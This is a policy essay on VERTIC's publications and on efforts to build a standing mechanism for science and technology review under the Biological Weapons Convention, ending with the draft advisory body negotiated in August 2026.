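# VERTIC on science and technology review under the Biological Weapons Convention

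## The Convention, its review of science, and VERTIC

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans biological and toxin weapons. It opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975. By May 2025, 189 countries had joined it as states parties. Biology has changed enormously since the 1970s, but the treaty has no standing body to work out what the changes mean for the ban. Governments have been proposing regular ways to do this since 1980.

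The Verification Research, Training and Information Centre (VERTIC) is one of the organisations that have written about the gap. It is a small London charity that studies how states carry out arms control treaties and how others can check that they do. It was founded in 1986 and launched its bulletin, *Trust & Verify*, in June 1989, according to its *Thirty years of Trust & Verify* (2019). Most of VERTIC's work on the Convention concerns national laws, and science review is a small part of what it publishes.

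### What the treaty bans and what it lacks

Article I, the core of the treaty, bars states parties from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes. According to *Science and Technology under the Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN disarmament office (UNODA), the ban covers natural and artificial agents, whether they harm humans, animals or plants. It also covers the means of delivering them. A laboratory may therefore keep a small culture of anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but keeping tonnes of it with no vaccine programme to justify the amount would breach the treaty.

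Three other articles matter for the argument over science. Article IV obliges each state to prohibit and prevent these activities at home, which in practice means passing laws. Article VII covers emergency assistance to states, and Article X covers peaceful cooperation in biology, which many developing countries regard as the neglected half of the bargain.

Article I does not mention the use of biological weapons, because the drafters left that to the Geneva Protocol of 1925. Iran proposed an amendment to include it in 1996. Other governments feared that one amendment would lead to more, so the states parties instead recorded a common understanding that Article I covers use. States usually develop the treaty this way, leaving the text unchanged and agreeing on how to read it at a review conference, held about every five years. They would normally reach any collective conclusion about new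 science in the same way.

The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspectors for nuclear safeguards, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has inspectors for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Larry MacFaul, VERTIC's executive director, pointed out in the July 2025 issue of its bulletin that the BWC has no equivalent body and no agreed measures for verifying compliance.

States parties did try to supply both. A group of government experts assessed 21 possible verification measures between 1991 and 1993, and negotiations on a legally binding protocol followed. Krasny (2024) recounts in *The Biological Weapons Convention* that the negotiations collapsed in 2001, largely because of objections from the United States. The protocol would have created an international organisation, but its last draft only allowed that organisation to set up a scientific advisory board later.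 Jean Pascal Zanders, an independent researcher on chemical and biological disarmament, takes this as evidence that the negotiators never came close to agreeing on a board. His argument appears in *Within the next 5 to 10 years, it would probably be possible…*, a 2021 essay on his website, The Trench.

The treaty has a very small secretariat in Geneva, the Implementation Support Unit. States parties must renew its mandate, staffing and budget at each review conference. In 2011, Spain alone blocked a modest increase on the last day of the conference.

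### Why the treaty has no list of agents

Article I bans any agent according to the purpose it serves, a rule specialists call the general purpose criterion. It contains no list of forbidden germs. Zanders, as a guest author in the July 2025 issue of VERTIC's bulletin, traces the idea to League of Nations committees that worked on a general disarmament treaty in the early 1930s. By his account, they rejected lists because chemistry was moving too fast for anyone to keep one current.

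The committees' papers largely support his account. In the League of Nations' *Report to the General Commission* (1932), delegates from fourteen states declined to list chemical weapons by composition because they wanted a definition that would also cover substances not yet discovered. They reasoned that chemicals "only become means of warfare through the use which is made of them". They also refused to grade gases by how harmful they were, partly because the grading would need constant revision. Their definition covered every substance harmful to people or animals when a state used it to injure an adversary.

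Later that year the conference took up the harder question of whether states could ban the manufacture and possession of substances that had no use except in chemical warfare. The League of Nations' *Reply to the Questionnaire Submitted by the Bureau to the Special Committee* (1932) conceded that a few such substances existed, including mustard gas. But any list would soon need amending, because ordinary research would turn up new poisons and a poison already on the list might acquire a peaceful use. The committee did not rule out a ban on the purely military substances, but it expected little from one, since any country with a chemical industry could make them quickly from common ingredients. Banning dual-use substances, which have both peaceful and hostile uses, would have crippled the chemical industry.

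The committee was even more pessimistic about bacteria. Virulent strains were kept in every bacteriological laboratory and in hospitals that treated contagious disease, so supervision could never be complete, and restricting work with them would hold back medicine. A British draft treaty of April 1933 then included what Zanders identifies as the first version of the general purpose criterion.

Defining a weapon by its purpose makes violations hard to prove, as the League's experts saw. An accuser has to show purpose, and a government can usually offer an innocent reason for a large stock or an unusual factory. Krasny finds the same difficulty in the modern text, where the words "no justification" depend on intent. This is why lists tend to reappear as tools for inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention has three schedules of chemicals for verification and states that they do not define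 a chemical weapon. The failed BWC protocol also had a list of agents, with a clause saying that it was not exhaustive.

The drafting has worked well for the ban itself, though. According to a 2023 invited article for IDSA, an Indian defence research institute, the intent-based definition makes the prohibition future-proof. A newly designed pathogen falls under Article I as soon as it exists, without an amendment or vote.

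The treaty cannot ignore science. Revill, Anand and Persi Paoli (2021) observe in *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the Biological Weapons Convention* that advances can change how useful biological weapons look to a government, weaken export controls, or improve the detection of outbreaks. Applying Article I also requires factual judgement. Whether a given quantity of an agent has a peaceful justification depends on how much a vaccine programme needs, which changes with production methods. States that agree on the treaty's wording can still disagree about a particular laboratory because they have different ideas of what the technology can do.

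The problem is as old as the treaty. In 1969 the US Department of Defense told a congressional committee that within five to ten years it would probably be possible to make an infectious microorganism unlike any known one. According to The Trench, that worry helped lead the United States to give up its offensive programme the same year.

### How states have reviewed science so far

Article XII of the Convention provides for a conference five years after entry into force to review how the Convention is working, and requires the review to "take into account any new scientific and technological developments". Strictly read, it required only one review, but states parties chose to repeat it roughly every five years. The article does not specify who should assess these developments or what should happen to the result.

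For the first three decades, the material came mainly as papers. Individual governments described the developments they considered relevant, and the secretariat also prepared a background paper for the 2001 conference. Each national paper gave one government's view, based on whatever expertise that government had, and no scientific body existed to check it against the others. Until 1991, states parties did not meet regularly between conferences. Yearly expert meetings began in 2003, after the protocol failed, and covered subjects such as national laws, laboratory security and disease outbreaks, but did not treat science review as a separate topic.

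That changed after the 2011 conference, which put science on the agenda of every expert meeting from 2012 to 2015. The fullest account of how this went comes from a roundtable that several science academies held in April 2016, with participants from 13 countries. Some participants thought the standing item had been useful because it brought scientists and diplomats together and any state could attend. IAP's *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (2016), the summary from the academies' global network, records more specific complaints. States had fixed the topics years in advance, so the programme could not follow a fast-moving field. Non-specialists talked too much. Invited scientists described their research without saying what it meant for the treaty, and specific questions from states parties went unanswered. Scientists' contributions tended to get lost in the general business of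 the meeting.

The summary records what participants said, and they did not vote on it. People who attend a roundtable on science advice are also likely to want more of it. Still, most of the points are complaints about procedure that anyone who attended the meetings could confirm or deny. Revill and colleagues repeated the list five years later as a fair account of the problem.

One remedy the roundtable discussed was a separate meeting with its own report. States parties eventually got this. The 2016 review conference ended without agreeing on a programme of work, so they agreed on one at a special meeting in December 2017. The programme gave science two days a year from 2018 to 2020, out of twelve for all the Convention's meetings. Those two days also had to cover managing biological risks, a code of conduct for scientists, biosecurity education and, in 2018, genome editing.

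The United Nations' *Report of the 2019 Meeting of Experts* (2019) illustrates what this produced. Ninety-six delegations from states parties attended, with three independent experts as guests. They discussed synthetic biology, gene drives (techniques for spreading a genetic change through a wild population) and the overlap between biology and artificial intelligence. On each subject, the formal report lists who spoke and records that delegations expressed "various views". The substance is in an annex that the chair wrote on his own responsibility, and the meeting recorded that this paper "had not been agreed and had no status". The separate meeting gave scientists and officials two days to discuss the science, but the older weakness remained, because the states parties as a body reached no conclusions about it.

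The rules made that outcome likely. Every meeting worked by consensus. The experts reported to a yearly Meeting of States Parties, which could settle administrative matters but had no agreed power to make substantive decisions. Iran in particular opposed giving it that power. Conclusions therefore had to wait for the next review conference. Zanders describes in The Trench's *Staring at disarmament's Rubik Cube* how delegates go through the conference's final report paragraph by paragraph on the last day. If one state objects to a paragraph and nobody finds new wording, the usual way to save the report is to delete the paragraph. A state can block even language it accepted five years earlier.

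The pandemic delayed the 2020 expert meetings by a year and pushed the Ninth Review Conference to late 2022, six years after the previous one. Governments at the conference disagreed over how to reflect recent allegations that some states were conducting research related to biological weapons. Krasny reports that this dispute prevented the conference from agreeing on the customary article-by-article review of the treaty. States parties would ordinarily have used that review to record a shared view of how six years of new science bore on the Convention. The conference did adopt a plan for future work, including a Working Group to recommend ways of strengthening the treaty.

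### VERTIC and its publications

VERTIC had been following these negotiations for decades. It listed 14 staff in July 2025. Its income for the year to October 2024 was about £1.7 million, according to NGO Explorer's page of charity data, *The Verification Research Training and Information Centre (Vertic)*. It has three programmes. National Implementation Measures helps governments write laws, Verification and Monitoring works largely on nuclear questions, and Compliance Mechanisms and Measures deals mainly with maritime sanctions on North Korea.

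In the 1990s VERTIC reported on the verification talks and on the idea of an international body for biological weapons. After the protocol failed, it turned to national laws, which states could pass without a new agreement. In 2003 it published the first study of how states parties had put the Convention into national law, and found large gaps. It then wrote a model law with the International Committee of the Red Cross, and in 2008 it began a funded programme of legal assistance. It has since supported more than 150 states, by MacFaul's count in VERTIC's bulletin. It has also helped to prepare experts for UN investigations of alleged use. More recently it has returned to monitoring, with a project that uses imagined weapons programmes to study what an outside observer could detect. The collaboration also led to a joint article on AI and bioweapons in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*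 in 2024.

VERTIC's publications have the same balance. Its *Background documents*, a reading list on the Convention, is mostly about national legislation: a 2016 report on implementing laws, a 2022 brief on how courts have enforced them, and bulletin articles on individual prosecutions. No title on the list mentions science review. But the newest VERTIC item on the list dates from 2022, so it omits the most relevant issue of *Trust & Verify*, published in July 2025 for the treaty's fiftieth anniversary.

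The bulletin prints work by staff, outside experts and practitioners, so its articles do not necessarily represent VERTIC's position. In an essay for the anniversary issue, Zanders, who does not work at VERTIC, points out the lack of a mechanism for assessing science. The Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust, a British foundation, provided most of the support for that issue. VERTIC lists the Ploughshares and Rockefeller foundations, the European Union and seven governments, including those of the United Kingdom and the United States, as supporters of its work on the Convention as a whole.

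## VERTIC's case for permanent review of science

VERTIC's publications present science review as part of a larger argument that the Convention needs permanent machinery and enough money to run it. VERTIC's staff wrote parts of this argument, and outside contributors wrote the rest.

### What VERTIC has published since 2004

Trevor Findlay and Angela Woodward wrote *Enhancing BWC Implementation: A Modular Approach* in October 2004, three years after the protocol talks collapsed. It was one of VERTIC's reports for the Weapons of Mass Destruction Commission, an independent panel that Sweden had set up under Hans Blix, the former head of the UN weapons inspectors in Iraq. As the name suggests, a modular approach builds the treaty's missing machinery in separate parts, so that governments can adopt one without first agreeing on the rest. In the July 2025 issue of VERTIC's bulletin, MacFaul says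 the reports covered national laws and verification, and does not mention science review. Pearson (2006) points out in *The Blix Weapons of Mass Destruction Commission Report* that the Commission did not necessarily agree with the papers it ordered.

The modular idea is still relevant to science, because states parties could adopt an advisory mechanism by itself. According to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), the Ninth Review Conference decided in 2022 to develop one mechanism for scientific advice and another for cooperation under Article X. This was a step towards a modular approach, but it does not show that VERTIC influenced the states parties.

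Scott Spence, who ran the organisation's legal programme, wrote VERTIC's next relevant article, "Resourcing the Biological Weapons Convention", published in the spring of 2017 during a funding crisis. That March, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States warned other governments that the money for the contracts of the Implementation Support Unit's three staff would run out at the end of April. Zanders printed their letter in Arms Control Law's *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament*. Brookings' *The Biological Weapons Convention at a crossroad* reported that Brazil had not paid its share for 12 years and owed almost $300,000. It warned that without a quick solution there would be no meetings after December 2017.

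VERTIC's bulletin returned to the subject in its Winter 2018 issue, with two articles by former interns at the support unit. Aurelie Buytaert compared the Convention's budget of about €1 million a year with the €67 million that governments had allotted to the chemical weapons organisation for 2017. In *State parties agree on BWC intersessional programme*, Amadori (2018) welcomed the new yearly expert meetings as a major success and reported that delegations had repeatedly asked for a way to monitor rapid developments in science. Under the agreed instructions, experts at the science meeting were to consider both benefits and risks, but pay particular attention to "positive implications".

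In March 2023 MacFaul, Sonia Drobysz and Thomas Brown published a brief from VERTIC's legal programme on the Ninth Review Conference. According to VERTIC's announcement, *The BWC Ninth Review Conference*, the brief analyses the conference's results and prospects, then surveys progress on national laws. The decision on scientific advice was one of several results.

The July 2025 issue has the most on science. MacFaul calls the Convention "startlingly under-resourced" and describes rapid advances in biotechnology, which now takes less money and knowledge to use. As a remedy, he says VERTIC will provide tools to help states adapt their laws, but he does not ask for a scientific body. Zanders, the guest author, in effect asks for one when he lists what the treaty lacks: verification machinery, a way to assess science and draw conclusions between review conferences, and institutional permanence.

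VERTIC has been plainer about verification. It states on an archived web page, *Verification and monitoring of human, animal and plant pathogens and toxins*, that verifying the Convention "would be a net benefit to the treaty", but concedes that the debate is highly politicised.

These texts support an argument with four premises: science moves faster than a five-year conference cycle; a ban based on purpose needs a shared interpretation; the existing meetings exchange information without assessing it; and assessment needs a permanent, funded institution. Zanders comes closest to holding all four, but he lists permanence as a separate need rather than deriving it from science review.

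### Speed, and the case of AlphaFold 2

Zanders writes that diplomats and legislators struggle to keep up with accelerating advances in biology and its convergence with other fields. MacFaul agrees about the pace but does not connect it to the schedule of review conferences. Some governments do make that connection. The *UK national statement at the ninth review conference* asked for a "systematic and structured" review of science so that the Convention could respond flexibly to new threats.

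If states parties reviewed science exactly every five years, a discovery made at a random time would wait two and a half years for review on average, and five at most. The real gaps have been longer. Oliver Meier noted in his introduction to the Arms Control Association's *The 2006 Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference* (2006) that the last full review had taken place in 1996.

AlphaFold 2, an AI program that Google's laboratory DeepMind released in July 2021, is a good test case. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Working out a shape could previously take a laboratory months or years. Many toxins are proteins, as are many targets of vaccines and drugs, so states parties could reasonably have asked how the program might affect both misuse and defence.

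The 2021 expert meeting on science could only discuss the question. States parties had their first chance to agree on an answer at the Ninth Review Conference, which approved its final document on 16 December 2022 (Mackby and Katakam, 2023, *BWC Review Conference Dispatch*), 17 months after the release of AlphaFold 2. They missed that chance when they failed to agree on the article-by-article review. In August 2023 the Working Group set aside three days for science and a fourth for a possible review mechanism, the BioWeapons Prevention Project reported, but the group could only make recommendations. DeepMind released a successor, AlphaFold 3, in 2024, and the next review conference is due by 2027, some six years after AlphaFold 2's release.

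The schedule caused the first 17 months of delay, and the failure to agree in 2022 caused the rest. A yearly cycle would have shortened the wait only if governments had been willing to use it.

A more basic objection is that slow review does harm only if something goes wrong in the meantime, and AlphaFold 2 opened no gap in a ban that already covers new agents. A defender of faster review can answer that governments also need scientific judgement to decide which materials to license and which laboratory work to supervise, and that six years is a long time to go without common advice on those decisions. This seems right to me in principle, but neither Zanders nor MacFaul gives an example of late review doing damage, and one would make the premise much stronger.

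### Whether a purpose-based ban needs shared interpretation

Zanders holds that the Convention's relevance depends on how states parties define the threat. He asks whether they still picture the large attacks of the world wars and the Cold War, or now think of assassinations, cyber attacks on laboratories, or techniques that weaken a population's immune system without spreading an infection. He expects the answers to help shape any future verification system and organisation.

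Bijl, Cürük and Ding (2025) offer the best reason to doubt that new science calls for new interpretation of the treaty. In *The INTENT Framework*, written for a competition run by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, they judge the treaty's intent-based definition of biological weapons future-proof, as the IDSA article does. Another entry, NTI's *Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025), argues instead that technology is outpacing the definition and that states should widen it to cover damage to infrastructure and threats that combine computing with biology.

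Bijl and colleagues are more convincing about new agents. Yet they propose a tiered risk assessment for applying the definition, which suggests that the wording alone does not settle real cases. Meier gave two examples in 2006, the development of "nonlethal" biochemical weapons by the United States and Russia, and some American biodefence experiments that appeared to cross the line Article I draws. Neither case called for a new definition, but governments needed to agree on where permitted work ends. The premise therefore holds for borderline activities but is weaker as a claim about new technology in general.

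### Meetings that discuss without concluding

Zanders credits the yearly meetings with bringing scientists and technology companies into contact with diplomats, but complains that only the review conferences can draw conclusions. The International Science Council (2025), a federation of scientific bodies, also wants a dedicated mechanism in place of ad hoc advice.

A British government statement to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 6th March 2018* (2018), said that the annual meetings of states parties had "authority to respond to these expert discussions", including by taking budgetary measures. If so, governments already had the power to respond and only had to use it. But any response required consensus, and the 2019 science meeting produced no agreed findings to respond to. By 2022 the same government was asking the review conference to give other meetings specific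 decision-making powers, which suggests that the existing powers had not been enough.

Masood Khan, the Pakistani ambassador who was about to preside over the 2006 review conference, defended the meetings on other grounds. In an interview for the Arms Control Association's collection, he said that discussions were more collegial and constructive because nobody expected binding commitments from them. A body that issued findings might lose some of this advantage, because delegates who must approve a conclusion have a reason to fight over each word. One way to reduce that risk is to let scientists write the assessment and leave governments to decide later what to do about it.

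### Permanence and money

The funding crisis of 2017 is the best evidence for a permanent institution, because a secretariat that may lose its staff within weeks cannot follow a scientific field for years. According to CBW Events, the Ninth Review Conference renewed the support unit's mandate only until 2027 and allowed it one more employee, but did not specify what that person should do.

Governments have proposed much larger bodies. Eliza Walsh, a legal officer at VERTIC, compared the proposals in the July 2025 issue. In December 2024, the United States and ten co-sponsors suggested an organisation that closely resembles the one for chemical weapons. It would have a conference of all states parties, an executive council and a technical secretariat under an elected director general. The secretariat would support science review, national implementation, cooperation, yearly familiarisation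 visits and investigations of alleged use.

Kazakhstan proposed an International Agency for Biological Security with a similar structure. The agency would run the mechanisms for verification, cooperation and science once states parties had agreed on them. Russia supported the plan on condition that the agency reported to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Iran insisted that any new organisation be fully independent of the Council, and opposed replacing the support unit before states had concluded a legally binding protocol. South Africa asked for a better-resourced support unit.

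Walsh endorses neither plan. She welcomes the subject's return and concludes that states need to discuss it further, drawing on the experience of the chemical weapons and nuclear test ban organisations.

The European Union holds that "form follows function", meaning that governments should agree on the tasks before they design the body. This is the main objection to starting with an institution. Science review is a modest task compared with inspections, and it may need only a panel of experts and a few permanent staff. A large organisation would also depend on the same governments that have paid late or not at all. Even a small panel needs secure funding, because someone has to organise its work and keep its records, but the case for a full organisation has to rest mainly on verification and the other tasks.

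### The objection from consensus politics

A sceptic could accept all four premises and still expect little from permanent review, because the Convention's worst failures have happened when governments had plenty of technical advice but disagreed about what they wanted.

The protocol is the clearest example. Government experts had studied verification for years before the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Ambassador Donald Mahley said it would "not enhance our confidence in compliance" (quoted in Dando and Whitby 2025). That was partly a technical judgement, but other governments had seen the same studies and reached different conclusions. Nor could a scientific panel have answered the most divisive question of 2016 and 2017, which, according to Hart in *Biological arms control*, was whether the yearly programme should mention a legally binding instrument as a goal.

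Science review has also suffered from these disputes. *What's Next?*, an analysis by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that the proposed review mechanism came out of the 2022 conference "only in a far weaker form". SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes Russia's conduct in the 2023 meetings as part of a campaign to undermine the international system against biological weapons. Governments also have honest differences over strategy. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* identifies three competing visions among them, including a return to the binding verification treaty of the 1990s.

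Supporters of science review can point out that it has been less divisive than verification. Before the 2016 conference, Russia proposed a scientific advisory committee and the United States submitted a paper on what makes a review process effective (InterAcademy Partnership, 2016). Agreed facts may also narrow a dispute, or make it harder for a government to disguise a political objection as a technical one. Still, states parties had not set up the review mechanism by August 2026, nearly four years after they decided to develop it. Experts who met in Geneva that month agreed that it should be strictly advisory (UNIDIR, 2026), so it would leave every government's veto in place.

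The objection is largely correct about collective decisions, but it is much weaker where a government can act on advice by itself, which is where VERTIC does most of its work.

### National laws and control lists

Customs officers and prosecutors usually need a list of agents, even though the treaty does not. An exporter needs to know whether a shipment requires a licence. The Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinate export controls, therefore drew up separate lists of human, animal and plant pathogens, as the CBW Conventions Bulletin (2004) describes. Unlike Article I, such lists name particular organisms and toxins, so they can become outdated as science advances.

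VERTIC's lawyers help governments write the laws that give these lists force, including export controls and rules for laboratory safety and security. In articles on VERTIC's reading list, Yasemin Balci reported on an error in American biological weapons law that led to criminal charges being dropped, and Thomas Brown on a fine that Princeton University received for exporting pathogens without a licence. Both cases show that enforcement depends on the exact terms of national law, whatever the treaty says, though neither shows that a list was scientifically out of date.

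With regular scientific advice, governments could learn when those terms need changing and act without waiting for consensus in Geneva. Countries with few specialists of their own would benefit more than members of the Australia Group, which already update their lists together. The International Science Council likewise asks for advice that reaches all states parties regardless of their scientific resources.

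### The study with King's College London

VERTIC's other link to science review is its research on monitoring. With King's College London, it adapted acquisition path analysis, a method from nuclear safeguards. Nuclear analysts use it to set out the plausible routes a country could take to obtain material for a bomb, and then choose inspection measures that cover those routes.

The researchers applied the same logic to hypothetical biological weapons programmes. They mapped each programme from the acquisition of an agent to a finished weapon and identified "observables", the signs that an outsider might notice. They then assessed which monitoring and verification measures could detect them. One test used the Convention's existing confidence-building measures, the yearly declarations that states parties make about their laboratories and activities. UNIDIR reports that this test revealed important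 practical gaps and that the declarations did not always capture the relevant signs.

Because the scenarios were invented, the study cannot show how often inspectors would catch a real violator. It also leaves out any route the researchers did not think of. That is a bigger problem in biology than in the nuclear field, where every route to a bomb needs uranium or plutonium and inspectors can measure both. Biological programmes have no such common ingredient, and much of their equipment has ordinary uses.

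The method lets governments compare verification measures by how much confidence each would give, how far it would intrude on legitimate laboratories and what it would cost, instead of continuing to argue over whether verification works at all. The comparison needs regular updating because a new production technique could add a route to a weapon or remove a sign that inspectors had relied on. A standing scientific body could track such changes.

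## How an advisory body could be built, and what states have negotiated

Governments could get regular scientific advice from a small panel of independent experts, from a forum where every state party has a seat, or from a hybrid in which an open forum supplies a small panel's members. The design determines who chooses the scientists and sets their questions, and whether one government can hold back a finding. The mechanism that states parties have been negotiating since 2023 is a hybrid, and would be far smaller than the full organisations that Walsh compared for VERTIC.

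### Small panel, open forum or hybrid

Governments usually nominate candidates for a small panel, and the head of an international organisation chooses among them. The same official, or the member states together, sends the panel its questions. Members speak for themselves, so they can record a disagreement as a difference over evidence. Bringing two dozen people to meetings costs an organisation little. Most states, however, have nobody on the panel. Even if 25 members came from 25 different countries, 164 of the Convention's 189 states parties would have to rely on other countries' scientists.

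In an open forum, each government chooses its own delegates, and governments agree on the topics together. The Convention's earlier expert meetings worked this way. Delegates express disagreements as national positions, as they did in 2019. Each state pays for its own delegation, so specialists from poorer countries often need a sponsor. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the analyst Richard Guthrie, 33 experts from developing countries attended the August 2026 negotiations with funding from five governments and the European Union. Because delegates speak for governments, they can also raise suspicions about another state's compliance.

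A hybrid body gives every state a seat in an open forum and leaves the drafting to a small panel. Scientists tried one out in Trieste in 2024. The weak point is the link between forum and panel, because any government could veto the panel's report if the forum had to approve it by consensus.

### The chemical weapons board as a model

The Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is the small panel that disarmament diplomats know best. The OPCW's director-general appoints its 25 members from government nominees, and they serve as individuals. The OPCW's budget pays for the board's regular meetings. Inspectors and the OPCW's Executive Council deal with suspected violations, so the board can advise on chemistry without passing judgement on any government.

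*Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Forman, Stevance and Popovici, 2025), a paper for the International Science Council, describes how the board gets its work noticed. The director-general sends the board questions, and members also propose topics for its periodic review of the whole field. After each session, the director-general publishes a formal response and uses it to highlight the points that matter for current negotiations.

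Their best example of the board's influence is an obscure question it took up in 2016 about the molecular structure of certain chemicals. After the board answered, the United Kingdom changed how it implemented the treaty at home, even though the answer revealed no new weapon. The United Kingdom could make this change without any other government's agreement.

A BWC advisory body could fairly easily copy the board's size and working habits, but the convention has no director-general to appoint members, ask questions or reply to reports. Forman and colleagues suggest that a respected official from the UN disarmament office could write the replies. Under the current draft, states parties would appoint the members and ask the questions themselves, and much of the argument in Geneva has been about how they should do this.

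### From rival proposals to a mandate

In 2011, Australia, Japan and New Zealand proposed a yearly review of scientific advances. That year's review conference instead put science on the agenda of its existing expert meetings. Russia's proposal for a scientific advisory committee failed in 2016, when the review conference could not agree on any programme of work.

In a 2021 UNIDIR study, Revill and colleagues tried to find out what governments would accept. They reviewed 20 advisory bodies in other fields, interviewed 19 people with experience of such bodies and read the earlier BWC proposals. They also sent a survey to all 183 states parties of the time, and 42 replied. Of these, 39 supported a systematic review mechanism. On membership, 23 preferred limited participation and 12 wanted some kind of open-ended body.

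According to the study, the replies are not statistically representative. Governments that care about scientific advice had more reason to answer, and Western states supplied 17 of the 42 replies, well above their share of the convention's members. The near-unanimous support is therefore weak evidence of what the other 141 states think. The split over the body's membership is more informative, because even among interested governments, about a third of those that chose between the two models wanted an open one. That was more than enough to block a small panel under a consensus rule. Revill and colleagues suggested combining the models.

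In 2022, the Ninth Review Conference decided to develop a mechanism to "review and assess" new science and left the design to the Working Group. The group received fifteen meeting days a year from 2023 to 2026 and had to work by consensus. The conference urged it to finish before the end of 2025 if possible.

By December 2024, the diplomats leading the science talks had written detailed terms for a two-part advisory body. The Working Group ended its fifth session without adopting them, after one state party broke with the emerging agreement on the final evening. The plan survived, and the following year Forman and colleagues called the draft decision "very mature".

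### The mechanism in the 2026 draft

Each state party could appoint one expert to the Review Group, the open part of the mechanism. In the version Forman and colleagues describe, a smaller Reporting Committee would have up to 25 members drawn from the Review Group. Experts would act in their own capacity. The Review Group would collect information and views from around the world, and the committee would turn them into a usable report with recommendations.

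Much of the detail comes from the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, an automatic transcript of the afternoon of 18 August 2026, when the chair, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, read out disputed paragraphs. The review conference would assign the Review Group its topics, and states parties could approve more between conferences. The Review Group would meet for four days a year and the committee twice a year for three days, all in Geneva. The committee could also meet online as often as it needed. Each year, the Review Group would appoint a chairperson and two vice-chairs from its own members to lead the mechanism. The mechanism could also set up temporary working groups for particular subjects.

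Delegates disagreed that afternoon over who should receive the committee's reports, and when. Russia wanted them to go to the review conference, arguing that Article XII gives the review of science to that conference. The United Kingdom replied that holding five annual reports for one meeting would seriously undermine their value. Iran wanted the Review Group to consider the committee's findings before they went any further. CBW Events reports that a smaller group under a Pakistani facilitator found a compromise the next day. The Review Group will report to states parties every year, and the review conference will receive a compilation of five years' reports.

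This largely addresses the complaint about five-year gaps. It also places a body of government appointees between the committee and the people it advises. How much that matters depends on whether the Review Group needs consensus to pass a report on. In August, delegates had still not settled the role of consensus in the new bodies.

The draft that Forman and colleagues examined required the experts themselves to reach consensus but let them include minority views. Forman and colleagues warn that governments might dismiss or embrace a dissent according to the dissenter's nationality. They propose that the experts make firm statements only where they agree, and otherwise set out every view without attributing it to a country. The experts could also state how confident they are in each finding, as other scientific bodies do.

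They also recommend that the chair and vice-chairs be scientists. The Review Group could score possible topics from 1 to 5 on criteria such as urgency, novelty and potential for weaponisation, so that the committee spends its six days on the most important ones. They want the experts to be able to raise subjects themselves, since a list that governments fix beforehand may miss a sudden advance. The draft leaves less room for this than they would like, because in the text Meyer read out, the Review Group needs the approval of states parties to add a topic.

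### Cost and duplication

States parties would fund the mechanism mainly through assessed contributions, the share of the Convention's budget that each must pay, and partly through voluntary donations. The formal meetings total ten days a year. A 25-member committee meeting for six days would require 150 expert-days, which is modest by the standards of international organisations but noticeable in the Convention's small budget.

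The greater risk is late payment. The BWC Working Group draft of October 2025 would add a 5 per cent contingency to the budget and build up a reserve equal to a full year's costs. A state three years behind on its payments could be offered a payment plan. However, contributions to the reserve would remain voluntary, and the payment plan is not backed by a penalty.

A government with strong laboratories may also ask why it should pay for advice it can get at home. Few governments have shared such advice with the others. Forman and colleagues count only twelve states parties that submitted papers on science or science advice between the 2016 and 2022 review conferences, besides papers from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. They attribute this partly to a lack of resources and partly to other priorities. A new body would help with the lack of resources,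 but governments with other priorities could still ignore its reports. The British response to the chemical board's work is a better answer to the concern about duplication, because the United Kingdom has many chemists of its own and still learned from that work.

### Who the experts answer to

Since governments would nominate the experts, they could send loyal officials with scientific titles. To limit this, members would be asked under the draft to declare any activity that might affect their impartiality. Russia saw no need for the paragraph, saying that it had no such practice and that opponents could use groundless accusations of bias to block an expert's work. Canada answered that scientists make these declarations all the time. Meyer, who was sympathetic to the idea, kept asking what would happen to an expert who lied, and whether anyone would blame the expert or the country.

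No state had a full answer on how to handle conflicts of interest. France suggested that candidates declare their interests before appointment, so that states could reconsider. The United Kingdom suggested that the chair of the relevant body review the membership of anyone who filed a false statement, while India preferred a voluntary declaration made in good faith. Germany said that delegations had removed stronger language from earlier drafts.

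Even a strict rule would not cover the most obvious source of pressure: an expert owes the seat to a government and may also work for it. Forman and colleagues recommend that governments find their nominees through an open call to scientists. That would bring in more candidates, but the government would still choose among them.

### Judging compliance

The draft mandate would have the experts report on scientific developments and their "potential implications for the implementation of the Convention". This does not include ruling on whether a particular state has broken the Convention, which some governments worry a scientific body could end up doing.

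The separation cannot be complete. If the committee reported that a new method let a small laboratory produce large amounts of a toxin, governments would view small laboratories differently, including their rivals'. Forman and colleagues also expect the mechanism to receive questions about the science of verification. A workable rule would let the experts assess methods and equipment but bar them from naming countries, leaving accusations to governments.

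### Why cooperation has to advance at the same time

Many developing countries will accept a science mechanism only alongside one for peaceful cooperation under Article X. The treaty gives them little basis for holding others to that article, since *BWC Article X* (2025) finds that each state party can interpret for itself both the scope of cooperation and the standard for compliance. Because these countries want the two mechanisms linked, the 2022 conference called for them in consecutive paragraphs, and in August 2026 delegates rearranged parts of the draft so that the two decisions would mirror each other.

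In the October 2025 version, a steering group of 20 states would recommend cooperation projects, and a voluntary fund would pay for them. The group would also work with the science mechanism to identify discoveries that could open new areas of cooperation. This gives countries with small research budgets a practical reason to want scientific review, which they might otherwise see as a search for new things to restrict.

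The drawback of putting both mechanisms in one package is that disputes over cooperation can hold up the science mechanism, even though those disputes have nothing to do with how 25 scientists should write a report. Importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals of export licences, while exporters insist on deciding themselves. In August the United States objected to the fund taking money from donors that are not states parties. The Netherlands replied that it was unlikely to give money if the European Union could not.

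### The August 2026 session

Meyer's draft report uses colours to track agreement. Green text has been agreed at a formal meeting, yellow text has been accepted only in informal consultations, and unmarked text is still open, with disputed wording in square brackets. Even green text is provisional, because no state party is bound by the parts it accepted unless states parties agree on the whole report.

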